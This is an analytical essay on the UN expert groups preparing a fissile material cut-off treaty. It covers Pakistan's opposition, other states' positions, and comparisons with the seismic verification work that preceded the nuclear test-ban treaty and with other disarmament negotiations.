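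If a reprocessing plant starts to extract neptunium from spent fuel, it is producing fissile material under the panel's draft, so the state must declare the neptunium and let inspectors check that none of it goes into a weapon. Under the American draft, neptunium is not fissile material and the state need not declare it. Many in the 2014–15 expert group were content to leave neptunium to negotiators or a later treaty body, and the preparatory group did not try to narrow the options further. The two expert reports therefore leave open whether the treaty would apply to such a plant.

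Under the same article, production means separation, so plutonium production takes place at the reprocessing plant and not in the reactor. The panel's draft therefore uses a narrower definition than some members of the 2014–15 group wanted.

By this measure, Hulan's two inches is a plausible estimate of the drafting left to do. A lawyer could turn a menu of options into treaty articles fairly quickly by choosing one option for each. But every choice would require some government to change its position. Russia's statements, for example, imply a weapons-grade definition. Its expert could approve the 2018 report without giving up that position, but Russia would have to abandon it to accept the panel's Article II.

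## What happened after the reports were delivered?

Both expert groups recommended that the Conference on Disarmament start negotiating a cutoff treaty. Ten years after the first report, Japan's foreign minister was still calling for talks to begin. But governments can move closer to a treaty before they negotiate it, so the lack of talks does not by itself show that the groups failed. Progress could take any of five forms.

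| Sign of progress | What would count | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations begin | A body with a mandate to write the treaty starts work on a text | A body that only discusses the subject |
| Options narrow | Governments give up some of the alternatives that the experts listed | A clearer list of the same alternatives |
| A government changes position | A state whose consent matters accepts something it used to refuse | A supporter repeats its support |
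| The knowledge is used | Officials or negotiators rely on the experts' work to decide something | A resolution praises the reports |
| Political attention lasts | Ministers and delegations keep putting effort into the treaty | The subject stays on an agenda out of habit |

Lasting attention is the weakest evidence, because governments can call for a treaty every year with almost no effort. A change of position by Pakistan would be stronger evidence than a change by any other state, since Pakistan is the one openly blocking the Conference. These signs could also miss a report that nobody is using now but that suddenly becomes useful later. In 1998, a long deadlock broke about three months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

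### Pakistan's case against the groups

In the autumn of 2017, after the preparatory group's first session, Pakistan told the First Committee that it had not accepted the 2015 conclusions and would not accept any from the new group either. Pakistan gave its reasons in a second statement that autumn, objecting to the group's "limited and incomplete composition", its "divisive genesis", its restrictive mandate and the "partial basis" of its work.

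Pakistan's complaint about the groups' composition is its weakest. Each group had only 25 members, and Israel, Iran and North Korea were missing too, but Pakistan itself says it chose not to take part. Both groups worked by consensus, so Pakistan could have blocked any conclusion from inside. It probably stayed out because joining would have meant accepting the Shannon mandate as the starting point, and because a report approved by its own expert would have been harder to disown.

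The General Assembly passed the resolutions by 166 votes to 1 and 158 to 2, so they were "divisive" only by the Conference's standard, under which one objection is enough to block a decision. Pakistan has applied that standard to other initiatives too. In July 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, as recorded in the United Nations' *Universal Declaration on the Achievement of a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (2018). No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. Pakistan sympathised with the frustration behind it but predicted that an initiative without all the key states would change nothing in practice.

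The objection to the mandate is much more serious. Most governments read the Shannon mandate as leaving the question of existing stocks open, but Pakistan reads it as covering only a ban on future production. Pakistan told the committee that the differences over the treaty's scope "cannot be wished away by creative drafting". Creative drafting is a fair description of how Shannon got his text through in 1995. Pakistan wanted a new mandate that "explicitly addresses the asymmetries" in stocks. The two expert groups could not have offered one, since the Assembly had told them to work from the old mandate.

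Pakistan did take part in the preparatory group's consultation in New York, the one part of the process open to every UN member. According to Pakistan's Press Information Department (2017), its diplomat Yasar Ammar told the meeting on 2 or 3 March 2017 that Pakistan was ready to consider a treaty covering past production and that such a treaty "would be in our interest". He said the treaty should cover every type of fissile material usable in nuclear weapons, and that a "representative and independent treaty body" should verify it.

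These remarks bear on several questions the experts had left open. Pakistan appeared to want a broad definition of fissile material, which would include the plutonium that India has separated from power-reactor fuel. On verification, it seemed closer to the experts who wanted a new organisation than to those who wanted to use the IAEA. This is more useful to a negotiator than another view attributed to "some experts", because it comes from the government whose consent is missing.

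It is hard to know whether Pakistan's offer is sincere, because a government that wants no treaty can safely demand one that the nuclear-weapon states will never accept. But Pakistan plausibly has a material interest in such a treaty, and nobody has tested its sincerity by offering it a concession on India's plutonium.

### Pakistan's position hardens

Each year the General Assembly adopts a resolution on the Conference's annual report. Since 2011 this resolution has referred to the 2009 programme of work, under which the Conference would have negotiated on fissile material using the Shannon mandate. Pakistan says that for years it stated its reservations about this reference but joined the consensus for the sake of unity.

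In autumn 2025 it voted against the paragraph but still voted for the resolution as a whole. It said that the Shannon mandate "has outlived its utility" and that the 2009 programme could not be the basis for any future work.

Pakistan agreed to the mandate in 1995, accepted a committee based on it in July 1998 and let the 2009 programme through before blocking it that August. By 2017 it was calling the mandate a danger to its security, and by 2025 obsolete. So Pakistan's position, the one that matters most, has moved further from a treaty since the first expert group.

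The groups probably did not cause this. Pakistan was already blocking the Conference before they existed, and its complaints about India's stocks and India's treatment in nuclear trade have little to do with the groups. The groups may have irritated Pakistan, but there is no sign that they changed its calculations.

Pakistan's 2025 statement also exaggerated a little when it complained that a cutoff would leave "thousands of tons" of material in place. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that the world's HEU and separated plutonium, including civilian material, total about 1,810 tonnes. The imbalance that Pakistan complains about is still real.

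### Could talks have started anyway?

The 2014–15 group concluded that differing views on existing stocks "should not be an obstacle" to starting negotiations. This is sensible as a general principle, since governments start most negotiations in disagreement. The history of this treaty also supports it. In August 1998 the Conference set up a negotiating committee, with Pakistan's consent, although governments had not settled the question of stocks.

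Pakistan no longer believes the mandate leaves the question open. The ambiguity worked while each side could read the text in its own favour. A government that thinks the mandate has decided the issue against it gains nothing from being told to raise the issue in the negotiations, because it objects to accepting the mandate at all.

A reasonable reply to Pakistan is that it could allow talks to start and block a bad treaty later. The mandate lets any delegation raise existing stocks, and the Conference's consensus rule would let Pakistan reject the final text.

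But it would be riskier for Pakistan to let negotiations start and block the treaty later. Having the right to raise an issue in negotiations does not guarantee that it will be dealt with, and a single state holding up a finished treaty would come under far more pressure than one holding up a programme of work. Other governments could also take the text elsewhere. When India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference in 1996, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote. India has still not signed that treaty, so moving a text to the Assembly cannot force a state to join, but it does remove that state's veto over whether the treaty exists. Pakistan avoids this risk by preventing a text from being negotiated in the first place.

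Replacing the mandate would not end the deadlock. A mandate that promised to cover existing stocks would need the consent of the nuclear-weapon states, as well as India and Israel, all of which have wanted to ban only future production. Any of them could block it, just as Pakistan blocks the current one. The experts' conclusion was good advice for governments willing to negotiate without knowing the outcome, but it was a poor forecast. Pakistan, the government that most needed persuading, had no member in the group.

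A more promising approach might be to keep the mandate unchanged and give Pakistan a separate assurance about India's power-reactor plutonium before talks begin. India would have to agree, and no government appears to have formally proposed this.

### What the other key governments did

China, Russia, India, Egypt and the United States all sent experts to both groups, so each had approved two reports. If the discussions had changed minds, the change should have shown in these five countries.

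| Government | After the 2015 report | After the 2018 report |
|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained on creating the second group, as it had on the first | Had still announced no moratorium on production by 2024 |
| Russia | Abstained on the second group, after voting for the first | Kept its moratorium |
| India | Joined the second group | Apparently still producing plutonium for weapons in 2024 |
| Egypt | Joined the second group | Voted in 2025 to keep the treaty on the agenda, but insisted on covering stocks |
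| United States | Joined the second group | Helped launch a new group of supporters in 2024, then attended only as an observer in 2025 |

Russia became slightly less supportive than in 2012, when it withheld its support from only one paragraph, but it still sent an expert to the second group.

Egypt's position is the best documented. In November 2025 it told the First Committee that a credible treaty "must encompass existing stockpiles" and that it wanted "a fissile material treaty and not a fissile material cut off treaty", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Cuba abstained for much the same reason, saying that it did not want "another selective non-proliferation treaty". Seven years after the last expert meeting, Egypt was making the same demand as in 2012, although its experts had spent about twelve weeks across the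 two groups in closed meetings with experts from six nuclear-armed states.

Egypt shares much of Pakistan's view of what the treaty should cover, but unlike Pakistan it took part in both groups and votes to keep the subject under discussion. This gives some support to the 2015 conclusion. Disagreement about stocks does not stop every government from working on the treaty, and has mainly stopped one that is still building up its own stock and worries about a neighbour's.

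The American change is mostly a loss of enthusiasm for the treaty. In September 2024, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, called it "the next step on the path to nuclear disarmament" (Kuramitsu, 2024, *New Group Seeks Progress on Fissile Material Treaty*). In November 2025, under President Trump, the American delegate told the First Committee that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate instead blamed Russia and China, and accused China of the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War.

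When the first group met, one could reasonably think that a ban on future production would barely constrain the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, because all had apparently stopped producing fissile material for weapons. Now that China is expanding its arsenal, the ban could become a real limit on it. This makes the treaty more valuable to the United States and Japan, but gives China a reason to be less keen. Pakistan's old complaint that the treaty would not constrain its advocates is therefore less true of China than it was, although China has never been among the most active advocates.

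### The Conference talks without negotiating

In 2015 the Conference had before it a French draft treaty and a very different Pakistani working paper on what a fissile material treaty should contain. Members discussed the subject informally that year, but they had no mandate to negotiate and so could not turn either paper into an agreed text.

Two years later, on the initiative of its Romanian president, Adrian Vierita, the Conference set up a working group on the "way ahead" to find common ground for a programme of work with a negotiating mandate. The group met on all the agenda items, including what the United Nations account calls "a fissile material treaty", which omits the disputed word "cut-off".

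In 2018, under Sri Lanka's Ravinatha Aryasinha, the Conference went further and created five subsidiary bodies. They were to look for areas of agreement, deepen technical discussion with the help of experts, and consider what could be negotiated, including legal instruments. Dutch diplomat Robert Jan Gabriëlse coordinated the second, which focused on a production ban.

This looks a lot like what the Assembly had asked the two expert groups to do, except that all 65 members of the Conference could take part. Gabriëlse's body also produced a report, which the Conference adopted by consensus, according to the UN General Assembly's *Treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2018). So within about a year, Pakistan refused in advance to accept anything from the preparatory group but must have let through a Conference report on the same subject.

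That consensus shows that Pakistan is willing to discuss a production ban in a forum where it has a veto. It is weak evidence of agreement on substance, because governments can agree on a report that settles nothing. Supporters of the expert groups had moved the work out of the Conference to escape Pakistan's veto, and they may have lost a chance to hear from Pakistan by doing so.

The subsidiary bodies ended with the 2018 session, and in February 2019 members were again arguing over a draft programme of work. The Conference set up subsidiary bodies again in 2022 and 2025. Pakistan regards 2018, 2022 and 2025 as the years when the Conference did real work, and argues that they succeeded because members took a "balanced and comprehensive approach" and moved away from the 2009 programme of work.

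The dispute is partly about what "balanced" means. The 2009 programme covered four subjects but provided for negotiations only on fissile material. Supporters of the treaty call that balanced because the programme included every major issue. For Pakistan, balance seems to mean that no issue advances faster than the others. The United States, Russia and others will not negotiate on everything Pakistan lists, so its version of balance has so far produced only discussions, which have covered every subject.

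If the test is whether negotiations have begun, the subsidiary bodies do not count. They arguably did more than the expert groups to get the right governments talking to each other, although each set lasted only one session. The 2025 arrangements expired in the same way, so members had to start again in January 2026. No news emerged of negotiations starting that year, which would have been a major international story after more than three decades of waiting.

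### The General Assembly asks for less

Hulan, the preparatory group's chair, presented its report to the First Committee on 19 October 2018, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2018* (2018). On 5 December the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 73/65, in which it welcomed the report, asked the Secretary-General to send it to the Conference on Disarmament before the 2019 session and urged the Conference to "fully examine" it. A year earlier Pakistan had said it would not accept "any attempt to force its report on the CD".

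The resolution also urged the Conference to do the further expert work on verification and its costs that the preparatory group had called for.

The Assembly had created both groups because the Conference was stuck, yet it returned their unfinished work to the Conference. It could have convened a third group by majority vote, or asked a much smaller panel of inspectors and engineers to produce the missing cost estimates. Hulan's view that the preparation was complete may help explain why it did neither. A third group of diplomats would probably have produced another list of options, so the sponsors had good reason not to convene one. But a technical study could have gone ahead without Pakistan's consent.

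The resolution also asked states to consider "measures that might facilitate the commencement of treaty negotiations and enhance confidence", and this part lasted longer. Five years later, on 4 December 2023, the Assembly adopted resolution 78/28, which called for transparency and confidence-building measures. More than 140 states backed that call, according to the *Joint press release on the Friends of FMCT* (2024), published by Australia's foreign affairs department (DFAT).

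A government can adopt transparency measures without the Conference's agreement. It can announce a moratorium, close or convert a production plant, or publish figures for its civil plutonium. These measures could also help inspectors later, because the experts had disagreed about whether states even knew how much material they had made. But a state can reverse them at any time, and the governments still producing material for weapons have the least reason to adopt them.

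After that, the texts became very short. In 2024 and 2025 the Assembly adopted only decisions, not resolutions. The UN General Assembly's *Treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2025) was a single sentence from Canada, Germany and the Netherlands that put the treaty on the following year's agenda and requested no other action.

The Assembly had used decisions on this subject before, in 2013, 2014 and 2017. In those years an expert group was about to meet or already at work, so it made sense to wait for the results. There was no such group in 2024 or 2025.

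Israel, Pakistan and Iran requested votes on even a one-sentence text about the agenda, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The committee approved it by 167 to 2, with 8 abstentions, and the Assembly by 166 to 2, with 9 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will does not list China, Russia or India among the governments that explained their votes.

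In 2012, 166 states voted for the resolution that created the first expert group. In 2025, after two reports, the same number voted to keep the subject on the agenda. Such totals can be weak evidence of support for the treaty. Egypt, for example, was one of the 167 states that voted in favour in committee, but it rejected the usual idea of the treaty when explaining its vote.

The 2025 decision brought the treaty back to the Assembly in the autumn of 2026. Voting on disarmament more broadly barely changed that year. On 3 December 2026, the Assembly adopted Japan's annual resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The previous year's vote was 147 to 5, with 26 abstentions. The resolution covers far more than fissile material, so these votes are weak evidence of support for the cutoff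 itself, but they show no sign of a sudden change in governments' attitudes.

### Has anyone used the experts' work?

In resolution 73/65, the UN General Assembly called the 2015 report "a valuable reference for States" and told future negotiators to take both reports into account, but negotiations have not started. So far, the reports' main users have been researchers such as Podvig, who advised the first group and has since built on its discussions in his own proposals for the treaty.

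Some of the same verification problems also come up in UN work on nuclear disarmament. In 2016 the Assembly also asked for a group of up to 25 experts on how to verify disarmament. According to the United Nations account, it first met in May 2018 under Knut Langeland of Norway. In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a further group of scientific and technical experts on the subject. Progress on checking warheads could also help with naval fuel, which raises similar secrecy problems.

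The United States voted against that proposal because of the cost. Egypt voted for it but warned that states might use talk of verification as "an additional pretext to delay" disarmament, according to the United Nations transcript. Egypt's warning could apply equally to the cutoff groups, since nuclear-armed states are under slightly less pressure to make a decision if they can point to a continuing technical discussion. But this criticism is weakened by the fact that they were under little pressure to begin with.

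### The Friends of FMCT

On 23 September 2024, twelve countries launched the Friends of a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty at the UN in New York. Japan had announced the plan that March, while chairing a Security Council meeting. Three of the members have nuclear weapons: the United States, the United Kingdom and France. The other nine are Japan, Australia, the Philippines, Canada, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. They set out to keep political attention on the treaty and win more support for starting talks immediately. According to DFAT's press release, they expected the Conference to pursue the treaty on the basis of the Shannon mandate.

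Eleven of the twelve, all except the Philippines, had sent an expert to the 2014–15 group. Kuramitsu reported that Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, said at the launch that it was time for the political will to begin negotiations that would build on decades of discussion among experts. The expert groups may have helped create a lasting circle of supporters, or the same governments may have supported the treaty all along. The second explanation seems more likely for most of them, since Canada, Japan and Australia had been campaigning for the treaty before the first group existed.

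Brazil has long wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks, yet it joined a group that asks for talks under the Shannon mandate, so it evidently still thinks it can pursue that aim in the negotiations. Italy voted against creating the preparatory group in December 2016, but its membership in the same group as Brazil makes it unlikely that this vote reflected real opposition to the treaty.

The missing countries are the bigger problem. Six nuclear-armed states had experts in the two expert groups, but only France, the United Kingdom and the United States joined the Friends. All three have announced that they no longer produce material for weapons. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which appear to still be producing it, have not joined, nor have China, Russia and Israel. The participants had no production of their own to stop, so it was easy for them to agree. A Japanese official told Kuramitsu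 that they unanimously supported starting negotiations, along with transparency measures and a moratorium on production.

The Friends held their first ministerial meeting on 24 September 2025, chaired by Japan's foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya. It lasted about 45 minutes. Ministers or senior representatives from Australia, the Philippines, Nigeria and the United Kingdom spoke, as did the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the members adopted a joint statement. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2025) listed the United States as a member but noted that it had taken part as an observer.

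The American secretary of state had helped launch the group a year earlier, so this lowered the treaty's status, even though the United States had not formally left the group. The Friends still deserve some credit for involving ministers in a subject that mid-level diplomats had handled for years. But their plan depends on the Conference accepting the Shannon mandate, which Pakistan declared useless within weeks of the ministerial meeting.

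### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's members meet roughly every five years to review how well they are keeping their commitments. In 2010 they agreed by consensus that the Conference on Disarmament should immediately begin negotiating the cutoff treaty under the Shannon mandate (action 15 of their final document). The 2015 and 2022 review conferences ended without an agreed outcome.

The 2026 conference also failed to agree on an outcome, so the NPT's members added no new joint commitment on a cutoff. In a UNIDIR article that November, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, Khotcholava (2026) described continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The members have not endorsed the work of the two expert groups either, because they last agreed on an outcome in 2010, before either group reported.

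A better result would have helped only a little, because India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT and its members cannot commit them to anything. The nuclear-weapon states could have promised their own measures at the conference, such as a Chinese moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons or fuller figures for military stocks. That would have weakened Pakistan's claim that the cutoff treaty's supporters give up nothing.

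Action 15, as quoted by the UN General Assembly in 2018, calls for negotiations "within the context of an agreed, comprehensive and balanced programme of work", a condition its supporters rarely stress. Under the most recent consensus among the NPT's members, starting talks therefore still depends on agreement in the Conference, where Pakistan has a veto and its own interpretation of "balanced".

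## When has technical work before negotiations led to a treaty?

Seismologists spent more than 17 years preparing a way to monitor a ban on nuclear tests before the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating one in 1994. The treaty, finished in 1996, used their basic design for its monitoring system. This is the best precedent for the cutoff expert groups, because the seismologists also started without any promise that negotiations would follow.

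### Two decades of seismology

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Underground tests are the hardest to monitor, because a deep enough explosion releases no radioactive debris at the surface and its seismic waves can resemble those of an earthquake.

In July 1973 seismologists met in Geneva under the committee that later became the Conference on Disarmament. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing concrete. They wanted one group to work continuously, with a consistent agenda and a clear mandate from governments. Many delegations agreed, and on 22 July 1976 the committee set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

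Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, recalls that governments limited the group to seismic methods for political reasons. It met for four weeks a year, while hundreds of people at home built stations and analysed data. By 1978 its basic design consisted of more than 50 stations worldwide, a system for exchanging their data and international centres to process it. Each country would routinely send a brief summary of every signal, including its arrival time and strength, and the full recording only on request. The summaries had to be brief because countries sent them by telex over the weather services' network.

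The group then tested the design, first through small exchanges in 1980 and 1981 and later in three large tests. The small exchanges showed that the weather network could carry the data, but also exposed technical problems.

| Test | Dates | Participation | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Summaries only, with data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
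| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Full recordings as well, and a fourth centre in Canberra |
| Third | 1 January 1995 to 20 February 2000 | 133 stations, 60 countries | Continuous operation, with a single centre near Washington |

Getting countries to take part was difficult in all three tests, which the group could not have learned from discussions in Geneva. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) records that only 27 countries initially signed up for the first test, and ten more did so after an appeal. The stations were so unevenly spread that the test could not try out every branch of the weather network. The second test drew slightly fewer countries, and the group regretted how few of them were in South America and Africa (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). Ringdal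 (1996), the group's scientific secretary, found that recruitment for the third test was harder and much slower than expected, and depended on countries giving each other money and technical help.

The seismologists had a great advantage over anyone working on fissile material because earthquakes gave them practice signals every day. They could test the system without anyone exploding a bomb or opening a secret site. During the third test, the data centre's analysts listed 99,212 events. Their bulletins also improved the earthquake catalogues that ordinary seismologists use, which gave scientific institutions their own reason to help.

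### What the test-ban negotiators used

The negotiators worked from January 1994 to the summer of 1996, so for most of that time they could consult people who were running a prototype. After the second test, the group had switched to a two-tier network, in which about 50 primary stations sent data continuously and about 100 auxiliary stations supplied it on request. The treaty has the same two tiers.

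The group also helped with the details of the treaty's seismic network. It met at the end of November 1995, mainly to recommend the treaty's auxiliary stations, according to *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer, 1995). It wrote technical specifications for the treaty's seismic stations and checked them in the third test. It also withdrew some stations that the treaty would not use and encouraged countries with planned treaty stations to join, according to its final report to the Conference on Disarmament.

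The handover was unusually smooth. North and Stead report in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna took over on the day the third test ended. The centre inherited the prototype's software, and many of the group's members went to work for the organisation or became delegates to its verification meetings. Ringdal led tasks in the organisation's working group on verification from 1997 to 2016, according to his institute, NORSAR.

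It is harder to show that the group brought the treaty about. The group's design was ready in 1978, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a full test ban, but those talks ended in 1980 without a treaty. The Conference did not begin negotiating until 1994. By then the Cold War was over, and Russia and the United States had stopped testing.

The negotiators also managed without groundwork in some areas. Besides seismology, the treaty uses three kinds of monitoring that the group had never had permission to study: underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Dahlman says that the group's seismic network served as a template for these. But the negotiators included low-frequency sound and the detection of radioactive noble gases even though, by his account, both techniques were "in their infancy" at the time.

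*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), by VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in treaty verification, credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when there was "little or no political appetite" for one. That is plausible, but the paper exaggerates when it calls the group the only continuing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War. The same Conference was working on a chemical weapons ban in the 1980s. The safest conclusion is that the group made the treaty quicker to write and easier to run once the major powers wanted it. Even the evidence for this comes largely from insiders. Dahlman chaired the group from 1983, and Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist, attended from its first session.

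### The 1958 Geneva experts

An earlier attempt produced a faster but less complete result. On 1 July 1958, after high-level talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, scientists from both sides met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts to determine whether they could detect secret nuclear tests. They generally agreed that tests in the air, on the surface and in the ocean would be easy to detect.

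Underground tests were the problem. The United States had carried out the first fully contained one, Rainier, only the previous September, so there was little evidence. That evidence was also confused, because the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismic stations had detected Rainier from no more than 400 kilometres away, then changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested.

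The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. The experts expected this network to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent in strength to a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the other 10 per cent to check that they were not tests. According to Console, the Soviet side estimated that there would be 20 of these unidentified events a year, and the American side estimated 100.

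The scientists agreed on a network but not on how often foreign inspectors might need to visit, the number that mattered most to governments. Formal negotiations opened that autumn and stalled, largely over inspections. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Its scope matches what the experts had found easy to detect, though public alarm about fallout also pushed governments towards it.

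Nobody built the 170 posts. Console notes that, judging by other networks, they would have worked down to magnitude 3 rather than magnitude 4, a tenfold difference in the size of the seismic waves. But Ringdal (1987) traced several features of later monitoring systems to the 1958 meeting, including a uniform worldwide network, international data exchange and clusters of closely spaced sensors.

### How the cutoff groups compare

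| | 1958 conference | Group of Scientific Experts | Cutoff groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the states able to block a treaty attend? | Yes | Yes, including India | Not Pakistan |
| Did the experts run experiments? | No, they used existing data | Yes, for years | No |
| Did the same people stay? | One summer only | Two chairmen in 20 years | Two groups with different chairs and a two-year gap |
| How close were they to the negotiators? | Talks opened within months | Reported directly to the Conference | Reported through the General Assembly |
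| Did the great powers later want the treaty? | Only a partial ban | Yes, in the 1990s | Not all of them so far |

A state can take part in technical work and still block the treaty that follows. India sent scientists to the first session of the Group of Scientific Experts and took part in the 1984 test, but it blocked the finished treaty in 1996. It objected over nuclear disarmament and a clause that made its ratification necessary for the treaty to enter into force, and better seismology could not resolve either objection. Pakistan also joined the group's work and has never signed the treaty. If Pakistan had joined the cutoff groups, the other experts would have learned more about what it might accept, but it would not necessarily have changed its mind.

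The lack of experiments is a more serious weakness, because the cutoff groups' biggest unsolved problems were practical, such as how to account for naval fuel without seeing its design. Experiments on secret subjects are possible. Dahlman describes a project in which Britain and Norway spent several years working out how inspectors could confirm that a warhead had been dismantled without learning how it worked. Two or three governments could try something similar at a fuel factory or a closed enrichment plant without the Conference's permission.

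Experiments also change what a group can publish. The report on the 1984 test needed consensus, but seven appendices containing results from national investigations did not, so readers could see what individual countries had contributed. The cutoff reports attribute differing views only to "some experts".

The cutoff groups had more continuity than the table suggests, since 18 states sat in both. But seismologists who came to Geneva every year until 1996 had time to build something, test it and fix it. Dahlman thinks the long mandate and stable leadership were among the main reasons for their group's success.

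He also values its formal link to the Conference, which made governments more willing to pay for stations and tests. The cutoff groups had no such link because the Conference was deadlocked. But the Conference also worked by consensus in the 1970s, when the superpowers let it create the Group of Scientific Experts because the group committed them to nothing. Pakistan let the Conference's technical discussions on a production ban go ahead in 2018 on much the same basis. A lasting technical group under the Conference might therefore be easier to agree on than a negotiating mandate.

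Three cases are too few to prove which difference mattered most, but the timing suggests it was the role of the great powers. The seismologists had nearly everything in their favour and still had to wait until the Cold War ended for a treaty.

### A treaty that works without being in force

The test ban is still only a limited success. It can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the text of an October speech by the association's director, Daryl Kimball, reports that the treaty has 188 signatures and that its monitoring system is running provisionally and works better than the negotiators had expected.

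The right to send inspectors at short notice is still missing, because it depends on the treaty being in force. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. The seismic data are inconclusive, and nobody can demand an inspection of the site to settle the matter. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

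The experts' network has therefore been useful for more than 20 years without the treaty entering into force. Technical work on a cutoff might also be of some use without a treaty, for example if a nuclear-armed state wanted to prove that it had stopped production. Checking this would require the state's consent, however, whereas a seismic station can detect a nuclear test from another continent.

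### Taking the negotiation somewhere else

When a forum is blocked, governments can also move the negotiation elsewhere. The Assembly adopted the test-ban text after India blocked it in the Conference. It did much the same for the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for international transfers of conventional weapons.

The early history of the Arms Trade Treaty resembles that of the cutoff treaty. In 2006 the UN General Assembly asked for a group of governmental experts, which met in 2008 and agreed on little more than the need for further discussion. The Assembly then opened the discussions to all UN members and called a negotiating conference that had to decide by consensus. The conference failed in July 2012, when the United States and others asked for more time. A second conference failed on 28 March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Five days later the Assembly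 adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and it took effect in December 2014.

The expert group played a small part in this. The vote succeeded because governments later negotiated a complete text that nearly all of them could accept, so the Assembly only had to approve it. The treaty could also do some good with partial membership, because each member checks its own exports. China, India and Russia abstained and the United States never ratified, but several large European exporters joined.

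Supporters of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went further and never tried to negotiate it by consensus. In 2016 the General Assembly convened a working group, open to all countries, for up to 15 working days. At least 107 states wanted negotiations to start in 2017. By the last day, members expected to agree on a report that only recorded both sides' views. Then Australia, which opposed the ban, demanded a vote, according to Rauf. The majority used the opportunity to add a clear recommendation to negotiate in 2017, and the report passed by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions.

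Neither cutoff group could have done this, because their rules required consensus. That autumn the First Committee backed the negotiations by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. North Korea was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Delegates then wrote the treaty in about four weeks of meetings, roughly as long as the 2017–18 preparatory group spent on its menu of options. They could work this fast because they left much of the verification for later and most opponents stayed away. The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021 and had 74 parties by October 2025, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A determined majority can therefore produce a treaty with little technical preparation, but no nuclear-armed state has joined this one, so it has not eliminated any weapons.

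### Meyer's options for a cutoff treaty

Meyer, the former Canadian ambassador who wanted to move the cutoff negotiations out of the Conference, suggested three ways to do it. The Assembly could set up talks, as it did for the prohibition treaty. The five NPT nuclear-weapon states could negotiate among themselves. Or the negotiations could involve a larger group of states that hold fissile material or have plants that can produce it.

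A treaty would not stop any production of fissile material if the producing states did not join it. This objection applies most strongly to talks in the General Assembly. If Pakistan, India and North Korea stayed out, and the five recognized nuclear-weapon states also stayed out, as they did from the 2017 talks on banning nuclear weapons, the treaty would impose almost nothing new on its members.

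Talks among the five would not stop production in South Asia either, but they could make the existing pauses binding. The main gain would be a binding commitment from China, the only one of the five without a declared moratorium. China might refuse for that reason, and it has previously insisted that the Conference is the only venue.

The larger group is the only option aimed at the right countries. It would bring in India and Pakistan, and states such as Japan and Brazil that have sensitive nuclear plants but no weapons. Pakistan could refuse to attend without stopping the others. But India would then have to decide whether to end production while Pakistan continued, and would probably refuse. The talks might take longer and still end with the same five states.

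Supporters of moving the talks to another forum can reply that a treaty may influence countries that never join it. India and Pakistan have not signed the test ban treaty, yet neither has tested since 1998. But Pakistan has kept producing fissile material through years of other states' moratoriums, so a legal ban among the five NPT nuclear-weapon states might add only a little pressure.

Talks among the five look the most useful of the three options if China will take part, because they could succeed without first settling the dispute between India and Pakistan. If China refuses, none of the options would add much to the existing moratoriums.

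### The groups on disarmament verification

Since 2016 the Assembly has also been preparing for a much more ambitious task, checking that states have given up nuclear weapons. It voted 175 to none to create a first expert group on this, which held three one-week sessions in 2018 and 2019. A second group held four in 2022 and 2023.

They were the same size as the cutoff groups and had the same consensus rule, but Pakistan took part. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to consider the role of verification* (2019) lists Usman Jadoon, an official from Pakistan's foreign service, who also sat in the second group. Pakistan evidently does not object to expert groups as such. It probably found these easier to join because they did not start from the Shannon mandate and nobody was asking it to stop producing fissile material.

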